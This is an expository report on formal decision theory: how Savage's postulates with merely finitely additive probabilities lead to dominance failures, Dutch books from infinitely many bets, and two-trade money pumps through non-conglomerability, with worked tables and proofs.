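Li and Yang extend the failure of dominance from particular examples to all Savage agents whose consequences are the numbers in some interval and who prefer larger numbers. Strict dominance requires the agent to strictly prefer act f to act g whenever f is never worse than g and is better throughout some event that is not null. Li and Yang prove that no preferences satisfy both this condition and P1 to P7 if there are countably many states. They prove the same for uncountably many states, assuming the axiom of constructibility.

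The proof in *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* starts from a null-cell partition, which every such agent has:

1. Take an event A of positive probability and divide it into null events E₁, E₂, E₃, ….
2. Choose an amount x below the top of the interval such that utility does not jump immediately above x. Such an amount exists because an increasing function has at most countably many jumps, and an interval contains uncountably many amounts.
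3. For each n, choose an amount xₙ greater than x whose utility exceeds that of x by at most 1/n.
4. Let g pay x in every state. Let f pay xₙ on each Eₙ and x outside A. Then f is better than g throughout A and equal to it elsewhere.
5. For any N, the events E₁ to E_N are null even when taken together, so the improvements on them add nothing to expected utility. On the rest of A, the gain in utility is less than 1/N. The expected utility of f therefore exceeds that of g by at most P(A)/N.
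6. This holds for every N, so the two expected utilities are equal and the agent is indifferent.

Each cell contributes nothing by itself, so any finite number of cells can be ignored. If A has probability 1/2, ignoring the first thousand cells shows that the difference is at most 0.0005, and ignoring the first million shows that it is at most 0.0000005. Ignoring more cells makes this bound as small as one likes.

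The act g does not have to be constant. If utility is continuous, the same improvement on each Eₙ works for any act that never yields the best consequence. The agent is therefore indifferent between each such act and infinitely many acts that dominate it.

Li and Yang's theorem guarantees only that f is better on an event of positive probability, but under the continuum hypothesis one can find an act that is better in every state. Some countable union of null events, B, has the highest probability of any such union, since one can combine a sequence of them whose probabilities approach the supremum. Suppose B had probability less than 1. The agent's beliefs conditional on the states outside B would also be convex-ranged, so some event outside B would have a null-cell partition. Adding that event to B would give a union with a higher probability, contradicting the choice of B. B therefore has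 probability 1, and the states outside it are also a null event. The state space therefore divides into countably many null events, and the proof works with A as the set of all states.

Strict dominance fails only if there is a null-cell partition. Suppose f is never worse than g and is better throughout a non-null event A, but the agent is indifferent between them. For each k, the event that f's utility exceeds g's by more than 1/k must be null, or f would have the higher expected utility. Every state in A belongs to one of these events for some k, so countably many null events cover A, and A therefore has a null-cell partition.

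The average of length and w from the previous section has no such partition, so an agent with these beliefs respects strict dominance even though they are not countably additive. The agent does violate strict stochastic dominance, however. Let f yield utility s at each number s between 0 and 1. To define g, we divide the numbers into the intervals from 1/2 to 1, from 1/3 to 1/2 and so on, and let g yield 0 on the lower half of each interval and rise steadily from 0 to 1 across the upper half. For every positive t below 1, both acts exceed t with probability (1 − t)/2, so both have expected utility 1/4 and the agent is indifferent between them. But f strictly stochastically dominates g, because f exceeds 0 with probability 1 and g only with probability 1/2.

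*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* presents the theorem as an advance over the specific constructions of Wakker and Stinchcombe. For countably many states the advance is small, because Stinchcombe had already noted that his example does not depend on the choice of λ. The theorem adds more by extending the result to uncountable state spaces, where a null-cell partition is difficult to find.

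### The conditions behind the theorem

According to the same forum post, the violation follows "unconditionally for every Savage representation, not just a hand-picked prior". This is right in that the agent cannot avoid the violation by having different beliefs about a countable set of states. But the post also assumes an interval of consequences and, for uncountable state spaces, the axiom of constructibility. If there is a countably additive probability on all sets of real numbers, a Savage agent with that probability respects strict dominance, because a countable union of null events is then null. Li includes the constructibility assumption when stating the result in a comment elsewhere on the forum.

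The conditional version in *Savage Without Monotonicity*, an abstract on the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) website, distinguishes two routes to a null-cell partition, one through countability and convex range and the other through constructibility. It also lists five ways to block the construction. Among them, countable additivity removes the null-cell partition needed in step 1. Restricting the states can do the same, although a finite set of states is incompatible with P6. Restricting the acts can exclude f, which pays infinitely many different amounts, and restricting the consequences can make it impossible to choose the amounts xₙ.

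The remaining item, an explicit dominance axiom, does not block any step of the proof. Adding it to Savage's postulates makes them inconsistent wherever the theorem applies, so one of the postulates must be dropped. Suppose an agent ranks acts by expected utility but breaks ties in favor of an act that dominates the other. It then strictly prefers Wakker's 1/n to his 1/(n + 1). Now consider a third act that pays nothing at the number 1, $1 at the number 2 and 1/n dollars at every later number n. Like Wakker's acts, it has expected value 0, and it neither dominates nor is dominated by either of them. The agent is therefore indifferent between the third act and each of Wakker's acts, yet strictly prefers one of Wakker's acts to the other, which violates the transitivity that P1 requires.

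The proof for countable state spaces is short enough that readers can check it by hand without relying on peer review. Li has posted a full proof online. The Manifund funding proposal *Three Impossibility Theorems for Behavioral AI Alignment*, which includes the theorem, names Yang as co-author and scheduled a preprint for June 2026. It lists as a risk that referees may object to the measurability conditions. The ICML abstract follows the same argument closely enough that Li and Yang may have written it, but the proposal does not mention the abstract, and their authorship is unconfirmed.

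### Finitely many consequences

The proof fails when the set of consequences is finite, because every act is then simple, even if there are infinitely many states, and the improvements cannot become arbitrarily small. Suppose an agent can receive any whole number of cents from zero to a million dollars, and its utility equals money. If one act pays more than another throughout an event A and at least as much elsewhere, its expected value is higher by at least one cent times the probability of A.

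The proof needs only infinitely many different levels of utility, not an interval of consequences. Utility is bounded under Savage's P7, and any infinite set of numbers within fixed bounds contains pairs that are arbitrarily close together. For each n, there are therefore a better and a worse consequence whose utilities differ by at most 1/n. Let f yield the better one on Eₙ and g the worse one, and let the two acts agree outside A. The bound in step 5 applies as before. Restricting consequences to whole dollars therefore doesn't prevent the dominance failure unless there is also a largest amount.

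### How slight the dominance is

Stinchcombe remarks that Wakker's example involves "not very much dominance". For any positive amount, such as a hundredth of a cent, the first act's advantage over the second is smaller than that amount with probability 1. The agent is also willing to give up a positive amount in every state, but only if, for each fixed positive level, the amount is below that level with probability 1. On the larger state space that Stinchcombe proposes, the two acts are equal except on a null event.

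The loss in a particular state can be much larger than these probabilities suggest. Suppose an agent with beliefs λ can either receive nothing or choose an act that loses $1 at each of the first million numbers and 1/n dollars at every later number n. The agent is indifferent because the first million numbers together have probability zero and the later losses shrink to zero. Yet if the number 7 comes up, the act loses a dollar. The same reasoning works for any cutoff above a million, so for every number there is an act that loses $1 there and that the agent considers as good as receiving nothing.

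The better act can even pay a full dollar more in every state. Suppose payoffs are in whole dollars and the utility of x dollars is 1 − 2⁻ˣ. Each additional dollar raises utility half as much as the one before, and utility approaches 1 without reaching it. One act pays n dollars when the number is n, and the other pays n + 1.

| Number | First act | Utility | Second act | Utility | Gain in utility |
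|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 0.5 | $2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | $2 | 0.75 | $3 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 10 | $10 | 0.99902 | $11 | 0.99951 | 0.00049 |

The second act pays a dollar more at every number n, but this raises utility by only 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. For any k, both acts yield a utility of at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ at all but finitely many numbers, namely those from k onwards. Their expected utilities are therefore at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ for every k. Since no utility exceeds 1, both expected utilities equal 1, and the agent is indifferent between the two acts.

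The agent would be just as indifferent to a larger improvement. An act that pays n² dollars at the number n also has expected utility 1, although it pays $9,900 more than the first act at the number 100. The agent is indifferent between any two acts if, for every fixed sum, both pay more than that sum at all but finitely many numbers. Bounded utility alone does not explain this indifference, because the agent strictly prefers the extra dollar if the coin determines n. The same utility function then gives expected utilities of 2/3 to the act that pays n dollars and 5/6 to the act that pays n + 1 dollars.

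Each act also has a higher expected utility than any of its possible payoffs. The agent strictly prefers the act that pays n dollars over a guaranteed million dollars, or any other guaranteed sum, even though the act always pays some particular sum. This is consistent with P7, which allows an act to be better than all of its own consequences. In the proof that utility is bounded, such an act led to a contradiction because improving it on an event of probability 1/2 had to make it better. Here, the agent is indifferent to improving the act at any single number.

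Stinchcombe is right that the dominance is slight when measured in utility, but this is true whenever f dominates g and the agent is indifferent between them. For any fixed positive amount, the probability that the gain in utility exceeds it must be zero, since otherwise f would have the higher expected utility. Calling the dominance slight therefore redescribes the agent's indifference and gives no independent reason to accept it. Someone who doubts that an agent should ignore the extra dollar will also doubt that it should assign probability zero to each number and treat the advantage as negligible for that reason, since one of the numbers is certain to come up.

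### Exchanges at indifference

An agent that is indifferent between two acts may exchange one for the other, but it has no reason to. Wakker describes the agent in his example as willing to exchange an act for one that is certain to turn out worse, and concludes that someone can make book against it. He is treating indifference as willingness to trade, as de Finetti does in his definition of a fair price. An agent with beliefs λ has a fair price of zero for the ticket that pays 1/n dollars, so under that definition it is willing to give the ticket away, which would leave it worse off whatever n is.

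Li likewise claims that a simple Dutch book can be made against Savage agents. But *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* labels the result "Not a money pump" and says that exploitation depends on further assumptions about compensation and trade. The two statements are compatible if the Dutch book consists of exchanges that the agent makes even though it is indifferent to them.

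Adding a small payment cannot make the agent strictly prefer such an exchange and still leave the agent worse off in every state. Suppose the agent holds Wakker's act, which pays 1/n at each number n, and a trader offers the act that pays 1/(n + 1) plus a one-cent bonus. The agent strictly prefers the offer, but the original act pays only 1/n − 1/(n + 1) more than the new one before the bonus. This difference is less than a cent from the number 10 onwards, so the agent gains from the exchange at all but the first nine numbers. To keep the agent worse off at every number, the trader has to make the bonus smaller than the difference at each one. The bonus then shrinks to zero as n grows, so the agent is still indifferent.

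The same limit applies to any finite series of exchanges if the agent learns nothing along the way. Each exchange the agent accepts raises expected utility or leaves it unchanged. If the final act is worse than the original in every state, its expected utility cannot be higher than the original's, so no exchange can have raised expected utility, and the agent must have been indifferent at every step.

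An indifferent agent can protect itself by refusing to exchange an act for one that is worse in every state. This rule only breaks ties, so it does not change the agent's preferences or violate P1. From any finite set of options, the agent can choose one that has the highest expected utility and that no other option dominates. With infinitely many options, there may be no such option. For example, suppose option k pays n + k dollars at the number n, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every option has expected utility 1, but each pays a dollar less in every state than the next, so every option is dominated.

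Exploiting an agent that trades only when it strictly prefers to requires either infinitely many trades or new information that the agent receives between trades.

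## Sure loss from infinitely many favourable bets

A trader who can offer infinitely many bets can inflict a sure loss even on an agent that trades only when it strictly prefers to. Adams described such a series of bets in *On Rational Betting Systems* (1962), and this report uses Stinchcombe's version.

### Adams's example

The states are the positive integers, and the agent's beliefs are an even mixture of two lotteries. In one, the winning number is the number of tosses until a fair coin lands heads. The other is the uniform lottery λ, which gives every finite set of numbers probability zero. The number n therefore has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which is 1/4 for 1, 1/8 for 2 and so on. These probabilities add up to only 1/2, although one of the numbers is certain to come up. The other half comes from λ.

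Suppose the agent's utility equals money for the small sums at stake. For each n, the trader offers a bet that pays the agent 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ dollars whatever happens and costs it r dollars if n comes up. The agent's expected gain from bet n is

1/2ⁿ⁺¹ − r/2ⁿ⁺¹ = (1 − r)/2ⁿ⁺¹,

which is positive whenever r is less than 1. If r is 0.9, bet 1 pays 25 cents and costs 90 cents with probability 1/4, for an expected gain of 2.5 cents. Bet 2 has an expected gain of 1.25 cents, and each later bet has half the expected gain of the one before. The agent strictly prefers any finite set of these bets to no bets at all.

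If the agent accepts all of them, it receives 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 50 cents. Exactly one number comes up, so it also pays 90 cents once. It therefore loses 40 cents in every state.

| Bets accepted | Result if the number is among them | Result if it is higher | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 | −65 cents (probability 25%) | +25 cents (75%) | 2.5 cents |
| First 3 | −46.25 cents (43.75%) | +43.75 cents (56.25%) | 4.375 cents |
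| First 10 | −40.05 cents (49.95%) | +49.95 cents (50.05%) | 4.995 cents |
| All | −40 cents (100%) | impossible | −40 cents |

After accepting any finite number of bets, the agent still thinks the number is more likely than not to be higher than every number in those bets. If it is, the agent keeps the payments and owes nothing. That possibility makes every finite set of bets worth taking, but it disappears when the agent accepts them all, because no number is higher than every number.

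The expected gain from the first N bets approaches 5 cents, while the expected gain from all of them is −40 cents. The payments approach 50 cents in both calculations, so the difference comes from the expected costs. The expected cost of the first N bets approaches 45 cents, because the total probability of the numbers up to N approaches 1/2, but the expected cost of all the bets is 90 cents. Stinchcombe describes half of the probability as "mislaid" when one lists the states one by one. With countably additive beliefs, the probability of a number above N would shrink to zero as N grew, so the expected cost of the first N bets would approach the expected cost of all of them.

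Any r between 1/2 and 1 gives the same pattern, with a sure loss of r − 1/2. The order of the bets does not affect the total.

### The same bets for a Savage agent

Adams's agent is not a Savage agent, because it gives single states positive probability. But a Savage agent with beliefs λ will accept bets with the same numbers if the trader offers them on different events.

The even numbers have probability 1/2 under λ. The trader sorts them by how many times they can be halved. The numbers divisible by 2 but not by 4 have probability 1/4, those divisible by 4 but not by 8 have probability 1/8, and so on. The trader then adds one odd number to each of these sets, which leaves their probabilities unchanged because each individual number has probability 0.

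| Bet | Payment in every state | The agent pays 90 cents if the number is | Probability | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 cents | 1, or one of 2, 6, 10, … | 1/4 | 2.5 cents |
| 2 | 12.5 cents | 3, or one of 4, 12, 20, … | 1/8 | 1.25 cents |
| 3 | 6.25 cents | 5, or one of 8, 24, 40, … | 1/16 | 0.625 cents |
| 4 | 3.125 cents | 7, or one of 16, 48, 80, … | 1/32 | 0.3125 cents |

Every positive integer appears in exactly one row of the full table, so whatever happens, the agent again receives 50 cents and pays 90 cents, for a net loss of 40 cents.

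The same method works against any Savage agent with a null-cell partition:

1. Take an event A, with a probability a strictly between 0 and 1, that divides into null events N₁, N₂, N₃, …. If the agent's null-cell partition covers an event of probability 1, half of that event will do.
2. Divide the states outside A into events B₁, B₂, B₃, … with probabilities (1 − a)/2, (1 − a)/4, (1 − a)/8 and so on. Convex range makes this possible. Any states left over form a null event and can join B₁.
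3. Combine each Bₙ with Nₙ to form an event Cₙ. Its probability pₙ is the same as that of Bₙ. Every state belongs to exactly one Cₙ, but the probabilities pₙ add up to only 1 − a.
4. Choose r between 1 − a and 1. Let bet n pay pₙ in every state and cost r if Cₙ occurs. Its expected gain is (1 − r)pₙ, which is positive.
5. All the bets together yield 1 − a − r in every state, which is negative.

Savage's utility is bounded, so it cannot equal money over an unlimited range, but it can over the range of these bets, which involve less than a dollar. The agent can also be somewhat risk averse. If r is 0.9, it still wants each bet, whatever it has already accepted, as long as the value of an extra dollar to it stays within 10% of its highest value across the range of possible results. If the agent's utility is a smooth function of money, the trader can meet this condition by scaling all the bets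 down.

Easwaran's version of the argument works with any countable partition whose probabilities add up to less than 1, so the cells need not be null. Such a partition exists whenever countable additivity fails. The agent sells a one-dollar ticket on each cell for its fair price plus a small bonus. If the probabilities add up to 1 − ε and the bonuses total ε/2, the agent loses ε/2 in every state.

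An agent can therefore respect strict dominance and still accept a Dutch book. Adams's agent is one example. It assigns every number positive probability, so if one act is better than another at the number 7 and nowhere worse, its expected utility is higher by at least 1/256 of the difference at 7. Another example is an agent whose probability function is the average of length and w. This average is convex-ranged and has no null-cell partition. The probabilities it gives the intervals from 1/2 to 1, from 1/3 to 1/2 and so on sum to 1/2, and the agent is certain to lose 25 cents from Easwaran's tickets on these intervals.

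Countable additivity is also enough to prevent these losses if the rules exclude certain infinite packages. Howson's condition is that only a finite sum of money may change hands. Stern and Kadane (2013), in *Coherence of countably many bets*, allow a package of bets at the agent's fair prices if the prices add up to the same finite total in any order and the package has a definite result in every state. They prove that the agent's probabilities are countably additive if and only if no such package loses at least some fixed amount in every state.

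### Valuing the bets one at a time

If the trader offers all of Adams's bets as a single package, the agent refuses, because the package loses 40 cents in every state. To find fault with the agent's preferences, a critic has to assume that approving of each bet commits the agent to approving of the package. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) calls this the Bet Agglomeration Principle and rejects it for infinite packages.

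De Finetti had already objected to the corresponding principle for fair bets. Howson recounts that de Finetti used the name "rigidity" for the assumption that a sum of fair bets is itself fair. De Finetti thought this assumption was strictly false, because people are averse to risk, but close enough to the truth in arguments for finite additivity, which involve at most three bets with small stakes. An argument for countable additivity has to extend the assumption to infinitely many bets, which de Finetti considered circular.

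If each of the disjoint events E₁, E₂, E₃, … has a ticket that pays one dollar when the event occurs, at most one ticket wins, so the collection is worth exactly as much as a single such ticket on the union of the events. Assuming that the fair price of the collection is the sum of the tickets' fair prices therefore amounts to assuming that the probability of the union is the sum of the events' probabilities, which is countable additivity. An agent with beliefs λ rejects this assumption for good reason, because each ticket on a single number is worth nothing to it but the full set is certain to pay a dollar.

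One could make the same complaint about finite additivity, since assuming that the prices of two tickets add up is assuming finite additivity for those tickets. But Savage's postulates, which do not mention packages, already imply that an agent whose utility is linear in money values a finite package at the sum of its tickets' prices. They do not imply the same for infinite packages.

The agent does accept some infinite packages. Suppose Adams's agent may take only the infinitely many bets on the powers of 2. Because λ gives the set of powers of 2 probability zero, the agent leaves out no probability when it adds up the costs of these bets. The package has an expected gain of about 4.1 cents, so the agent takes it. The agent can tell which infinite packages are worth having, and it ranks them consistently.

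The circularity objection is less effective if the trader offers the bets separately. The agent then uses its own preferences to decide on each one, and the sure loss follows by arithmetic, without any principle about packages. The agent accepts each bet even if it expects to accept all the others. Without bet 1, for example, the others are worth −42.5 cents to it, since they yield 25 cents if the number is 1 and −65 cents otherwise. With bet 1, the total is −40 cents, so the agent accepts bet 1. The same reasoning applies to every other bet.

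### Whether anyone can make infinitely many trades

Nobody can complete infinitely many separate transactions, and de Finetti's theorem guarantees that no finite number of them will produce a sure loss. Stinchcombe acknowledges that critics can dismiss the bets as "fictitious" for this reason. Savage is poorly placed to make this objection because he insisted on ranking acts with infinitely many consequences.

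A better reply is that the trader can arrange the bets so that only finitely many happen in any state. Stern and Kadane mention the strategy "bet on heads until heads is observed", which has no upper limit on the number of bets. A similar strategy works against an agent with beliefs λ. The trader first offers the agent 1/3 of a dollar in exchange for a promise to pay $1 if the number is 1. Someone then reveals whether it is 1. If it isn't, the trader offers 1/9 of a dollar for a promise to pay $1 if the number is 2, and so on until the number is revealed.

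After learning that the number is not among the first few, the agent still assigns probability zero to each later number, so it accepts each offer. If the number is n, trading stops after n offers. By then the agent has received less than 50 cents in total and has to pay a dollar. It therefore loses more than 50 cents in every state, after only finitely many trades.

This could not happen if the number were how many tosses a fair coin takes to land heads. Each time the coin landed tails, the agent would give heads on the next toss a probability of 1/2, so it would demand more than 50 cents for each promise. After two promises it would have received more than the dollar it might owe.

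The trader still needs to be able to continue for as long as it takes. A trader who must stop after a million offers cannot guarantee a profit, because the number may be higher than a million. In that case, which has probability 1 under λ, the agent keeps nearly 50 cents. Every actual trader has a limit of this kind, so these bets cannot exploit the agent in practice. Another pump, which relies on the agent's conditional beliefs, needs only two trades.

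### Infinite decisions that trap countably additive agents

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Dutch book arguments have no force when there are infinitely many bets. They describe several puzzles in which infinitely many attractive choices lead to disaster. Some of these puzzles arise for agents whose beliefs are countably additive.

One puzzle adapts a Dutch book that Vann McGee published in 1999. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails.

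| Bet | The agent loses | The agent wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if on toss 1 | $9 if on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if on toss 2 | $21 if on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if on toss 3 | $45 if on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

Later bets follow the same pattern. An agent whose utility equals money finds each of them favourable. But whichever toss first lands tails, the agent loses $1 more on the next bet than it wins on the current one, so it loses $1 in every state, even though its beliefs about the coin are ordinary.

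This series of bets does not work against a Savage agent with the same beliefs, because Savage's postulates require its utility to be bounded. The first N bets leave the agent a dollar poorer if the first tails comes before toss N. The probability that it comes on toss N or later shrinks to zero as N grows, and with bounded utility even a huge prize on toss N cannot make up for that. The expected utility of the first N bets therefore approaches the utility of losing a dollar, so the agent must refuse some bet. Arntzenius and colleagues would rather not require bounded utility. They imagine a Methuselah who would give up a dollar for any chance, however small, of a long enough extension of his life, and they see nothing incoherent in his preferences. This is an objection to Savage's P7, but it does not help a Savage agent that has lost money on Adams's bets.

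In *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, Lopez-Wild (2026) also separates Adams's bets from McGee's by the size of the stakes. He relies on a theorem by the statistician David Freedman, which allows an infinite series of bets only if the agent's running total stays within some fixed limit at every stage and in every state. Under this rule, a Dutch book exists exactly when the agent's probabilities are not countably additive. Adams's bets qualify because the running total always stays between −65 and +50 cents, but McGee's do not, since more than three million dollars can depend on toss 20. Lopez-Wild concludes that countably additive agents suffer only unavoidable losses, whereas other agents suffer losses they could have avoided by having different beliefs.

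He also describes the permitted series as those that "converge in mean", meaning that the expected value of the running total approaches the expected value of the whole. Adams's bets do not fit this description, because the agent's expected running total approaches a gain of 5 cents, while the expected value of the whole is a loss of 40 cents. No Dutch book of fair or favourable bets could meet this condition, because the expected running total is never negative and so cannot approach a negative number. The argument therefore has to rest on the limit on stakes. Lopez-Wild defends that limit on the grounds that real gamblers have a fixed amount of cash, but they also make a limited number of bets, so an appeal to realism would exclude Adams's series as well.

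Limiting the size of the final result is not enough to protect countably additive agents from a sure loss. Stern and Kadane report a theorem by Beam that even an agent with a uniform distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1 can face a sure loss from a series of bets whose total result is definite in every state and stays within a fixed limit. Beam's construction uses bets whose prices add up to different totals in different orders.

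In another puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, the beliefs are countably additive and the stakes are small. Gretel throws a dart at a square board and thinks it will hit a certain region with probability 1/3. She accepts a bet that pays $2 if the dart misses the region and costs $3 if it hits. The board also divides into uncountably many sets of points, and conditional on the dart landing in any one of them, her probability that it hit the region is 2/3. For each set, she accepts a bet that applies only if the dart lands in that set, and that pays $2 if the dart hits the region and costs $3 if it misses. Exactly one of these conditional bets takes effect, so she loses $1 overall whether the dart hits or misses the region.

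But each of the sets has probability zero, so a Savage agent is certain that any particular conditional bet will be void and is indifferent to it. Gretel's preference for the bets depends on probabilities conditional on null events, which Savage's postulates do not supply.

Satan's apple is harder to dismiss, because it involves neither probabilities nor large stakes. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but she will have to leave the Garden if she takes infinitely many. She cares most about staying, and after that about eating as much apple as possible. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1, since one piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number. The same is true of every other piece, but if she takes them all, she has to leave.

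If Eve chooses all her pieces at once, Arntzenius and colleagues advise her to compare whole selections instead of single pieces. No selection is best, but any finite one is better than the whole apple. If she chooses piece by piece and can bind herself in advance, she should commit to taking, say, the first million and then stopping. If she cannot bind herself and believes that her present choice does not influence her later ones, they accept that she should take every piece. In their view, she then suffers because she cannot commit herself, and her choices are not irrational. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that excusing decision rules in this way has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting the excuse.

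Adams's bets have the same structure as the apple problem. Adding any one bet to any selection of the others improves that selection, but taking all of them is worse than taking none. An agent that can bind itself should accept the first million bets and stop, for an expected gain of almost 5 cents.

The apple case shows that a rational agent can end up worse off through infinitely many choices, so a sure loss from infinitely many bets does not by itself prove that an agent is irrational. But Eve's loss comes from the terms of the offer, which penalise taking infinitely many pieces, and no change in her beliefs would prevent it. Adams's bets carry no such penalty. They are separate contracts for small sums, and their results add up. An agent with countably additive beliefs would have refused some of them, but could not have believed that all the integers are equally likely. Someone with good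 reason for that belief may not think it worth giving up for protection against a trader who can offer infinitely many bets.

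## Sure loss from a question with infinitely many answers

Adams's bets require infinitely many trades, or at least no upper limit on their number. *A Conflict between Finite Additivity and Avoiding Dutch Book* (Seidenfeld and Schervish, 1983) gives a money pump that needs only two trades. Between the trades, the agent learns the answer to a question with infinitely many possible answers, each of which would reverse the agent's preference between the same two acts.

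### Dubins's example

The pump relies on an example from *Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations* (Dubins 1975). A fair coin determines how someone will choose a positive integer. If the coin lands tails, the integer comes from the coin lottery, in which the number n has probability 1/2ⁿ. If it lands heads, a second toss decides between the coin lottery and the uniform lottery λ. The agent will learn the number but not how the coins landed.

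The probability of getting tails and the number n is 1/2 × 1/2ⁿ. The probability of getting heads and the number n is half that, because the coin lottery follows heads only half the time and λ gives each number probability zero.

| Number | With tails | With heads | Total | Probability of heads, given the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 1/3 |
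| 3 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 3/32 | 1/3 |
| n | 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ | 1/2ⁿ⁺² | 3/2ⁿ⁺² | 1/3 |
| Sum over all numbers | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | |

Heads has probability 1/2 before the agent learns the number and 1/3 afterwards, whatever the number is. The agent knows this in advance. The probabilities of the numbers add up to only 3/4, and the missing quarter is the probability that the number comes from λ. Once the agent hears a particular number, it is certain that the number came from the coin lottery, which is twice as likely to follow tails as heads. (On the larger state space that Stinchcombe proposes, the missing quarter belongs to a set of added states.)

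A probability is conglomerable in a partition if the probability of every event lies within the range of its conditional probabilities over the cells. Dubins's example violates this condition because the event has probability 1/2 but conditional probability 1/3 in every cell. De Finetti discovered such violations around 1930. They cannot occur in a finite partition, where the probability of an event is the average of its conditional probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of the cells, which add up to 1. In Dubins's example the weights add up to only 3/4, so the weighted sum is 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 instead of 1/2.

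An agent with these beliefs is not a Savage agent, since it gives single states positive probability. But λ by itself leads to the same shift. Suppose the agent has beliefs λ and wants to know whether a number is odd. Someone sorts the integers into groups and tells the agent which group contains the number:

| Group | Even members | Probability | Odd members | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
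| 1 | 2, 6, 10, … | 1/4 | 3, 11, 19, … and 1 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 4, 12, 20, … | 1/8 | 7, 23, 39, … and 5 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 8, 24, 40, … | 1/16 | 15, 47, 79, … and 9 | 1/32 |

Each even number goes into a group according to how many times it can be halved. Each of the odd numbers 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on goes into a group according to how many times the integer after it can be halved. The remaining odd numbers, 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on, make up a quarter of the integers, and each group receives one of them. Half the integers are odd, but given any group, the number is odd with probability 1/3.

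This would not happen in a lottery over the first million numbers. Groups 20 to 250,000 would each contain a single odd number, and together they would hold almost a quarter of the numbers. An agent told that the number was in one of these groups would be certain that it was odd, which would bring the average back to 1/2. In longer lotteries, the one-member groups begin further along the list but still hold about a quarter of the numbers, whereas under λ there are no one-member groups.

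### The two trades

In Stinchcombe's version of the pump, the agent chooses between a prize worth 35 utils (units of utility) in every state and a gamble that yields 0 utils if the coin lands heads and 60 if it lands tails. Before the agent learns the number, the gamble's expected utility is 1/2 × 60 = 30, so the agent prefers the prize. After the agent learns the number, whatever it is, the gamble's expected utility is 2/3 × 60 = 40, so the agent prefers the gamble.

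Suppose the agent starts with the gamble and a trader charges 2 utils for each exchange. The agent exchanges the gamble for the prize, because 35 − 2 = 33 is more than 30. After the agent learns the number, the trader offers to exchange the prize for the original gamble, and the agent accepts because 40 − 4 = 36 is more than 33.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Without trading | 0 | 60 |
| After the first trade | 33 | 33 |
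| After the second trade | −4 | 56 |

The agent has its original gamble back and is 4 utils worse off whatever happens, even though it strictly preferred each trade to no trade. Any fee below 5 utils works, so the trader can take almost 10 in total. The trader makes the same offer after every answer, so it does not need to know the number.

Seidenfeld and colleagues show how to turn any failure of conglomerability into a set of bets with a sure loss. In Dubins's example, the agent would pay 47 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. For each n, it would also pay 64 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on tails, with a full refund if the number is not n. Only one of these conditional purchases takes effect, so the agent spends $1.11 and collects $1, losing 11 cents in every state. This version requires the agent to accept infinitely many bets in advance, so the objections to Adams's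 bets apply. The two-trade pump avoids these objections because the trader waits for the answer.

But the pump still requires infinitely many possible answers. Suppose the announcer names only numbers up to 10 and otherwise says "higher". The agent hears "higher" with probability slightly more than 1/4, and then becomes 99.8% certain of heads, since the number probably came from λ. It refuses the second trade, keeping 33 utils rather than exchanging them for a gamble that will almost certainly pay nothing. With this possibility included, accepting the first trade has an expected value of about 35 utils, compared with 30 for refusing. Raising the limit to a million makes little difference, because the probability of "higher" never falls below 1/4.

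Every real announcer has some such limit. Even so, Seidenfeld and Schervish's pump is less idealised than Adams's bets, because each possible answer is a whole number and the trader needs at most two trades.

### Sure-thing reasoning with infinitely many cells

Savage introduced the sure-thing principle with a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before an election. He would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result. The agent in Dubins's example would choose the gamble if it knew the number, whatever it was, but chooses the prize when it does not know.

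This does not violate P2, which concerns two acts that agree on some event. P2 supports the businessman's reasoning when there are finitely many cells, because one can change one act into the other cell by cell, improving it each time. With infinitely many cells, there is no last improvement, and the expected value can drop when one passes to the limit.

Start with the prize of 35 utils in every state. Replace it with the gamble if the number is 1, then also if the number is 2, and so on:

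| Numbers for which the agent has the gamble | Expected value |
|---|---|
| None | 35 |
| 1 | 36.875 |
| 1 and 2 | 37.8125 |
| 1 to 10 | 38.746 |
| All | 30 |

Each replacement adds 5 utils times the probability of the number. The total approaches 38.75, but the gamble by itself is worth only 30. The difference of 8.75 utils comes from the quarter of the probability that belongs to no particular number. After any finite number of replacements, the agent still expects the prize of 35 utils with at least that probability. Once it has replaced the prize for every number, it expects nothing from that quarter, because λ is used only after heads.

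Adding a countable sure-thing principle to Savage's postulates would force the agent's beliefs to be countably additive. Under this principle, an agent that prefers f to g given each cell of a countable partition also prefers f to g overall. If every set of states is an event, the enlarged list of postulates would therefore be inconsistent when there are countably many states or when the continuum hypothesis is true.

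### How far conditional probabilities can shift

Countably additive probabilities are conglomerable in every countable partition, because the probabilities of the cells add up to 1 and the weighted average works as it does for finite partitions. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1984), in *The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities*, proved that every merely finitely additive probability on a σ-algebra is non-conglomerable in some countable partition, given mild conditions that every Savage agent meets. Because a Savage agent's probability has convex range, we can choose such a partition so that every cell has positive probability. The agent's preferences then determine what it will do after each answer.

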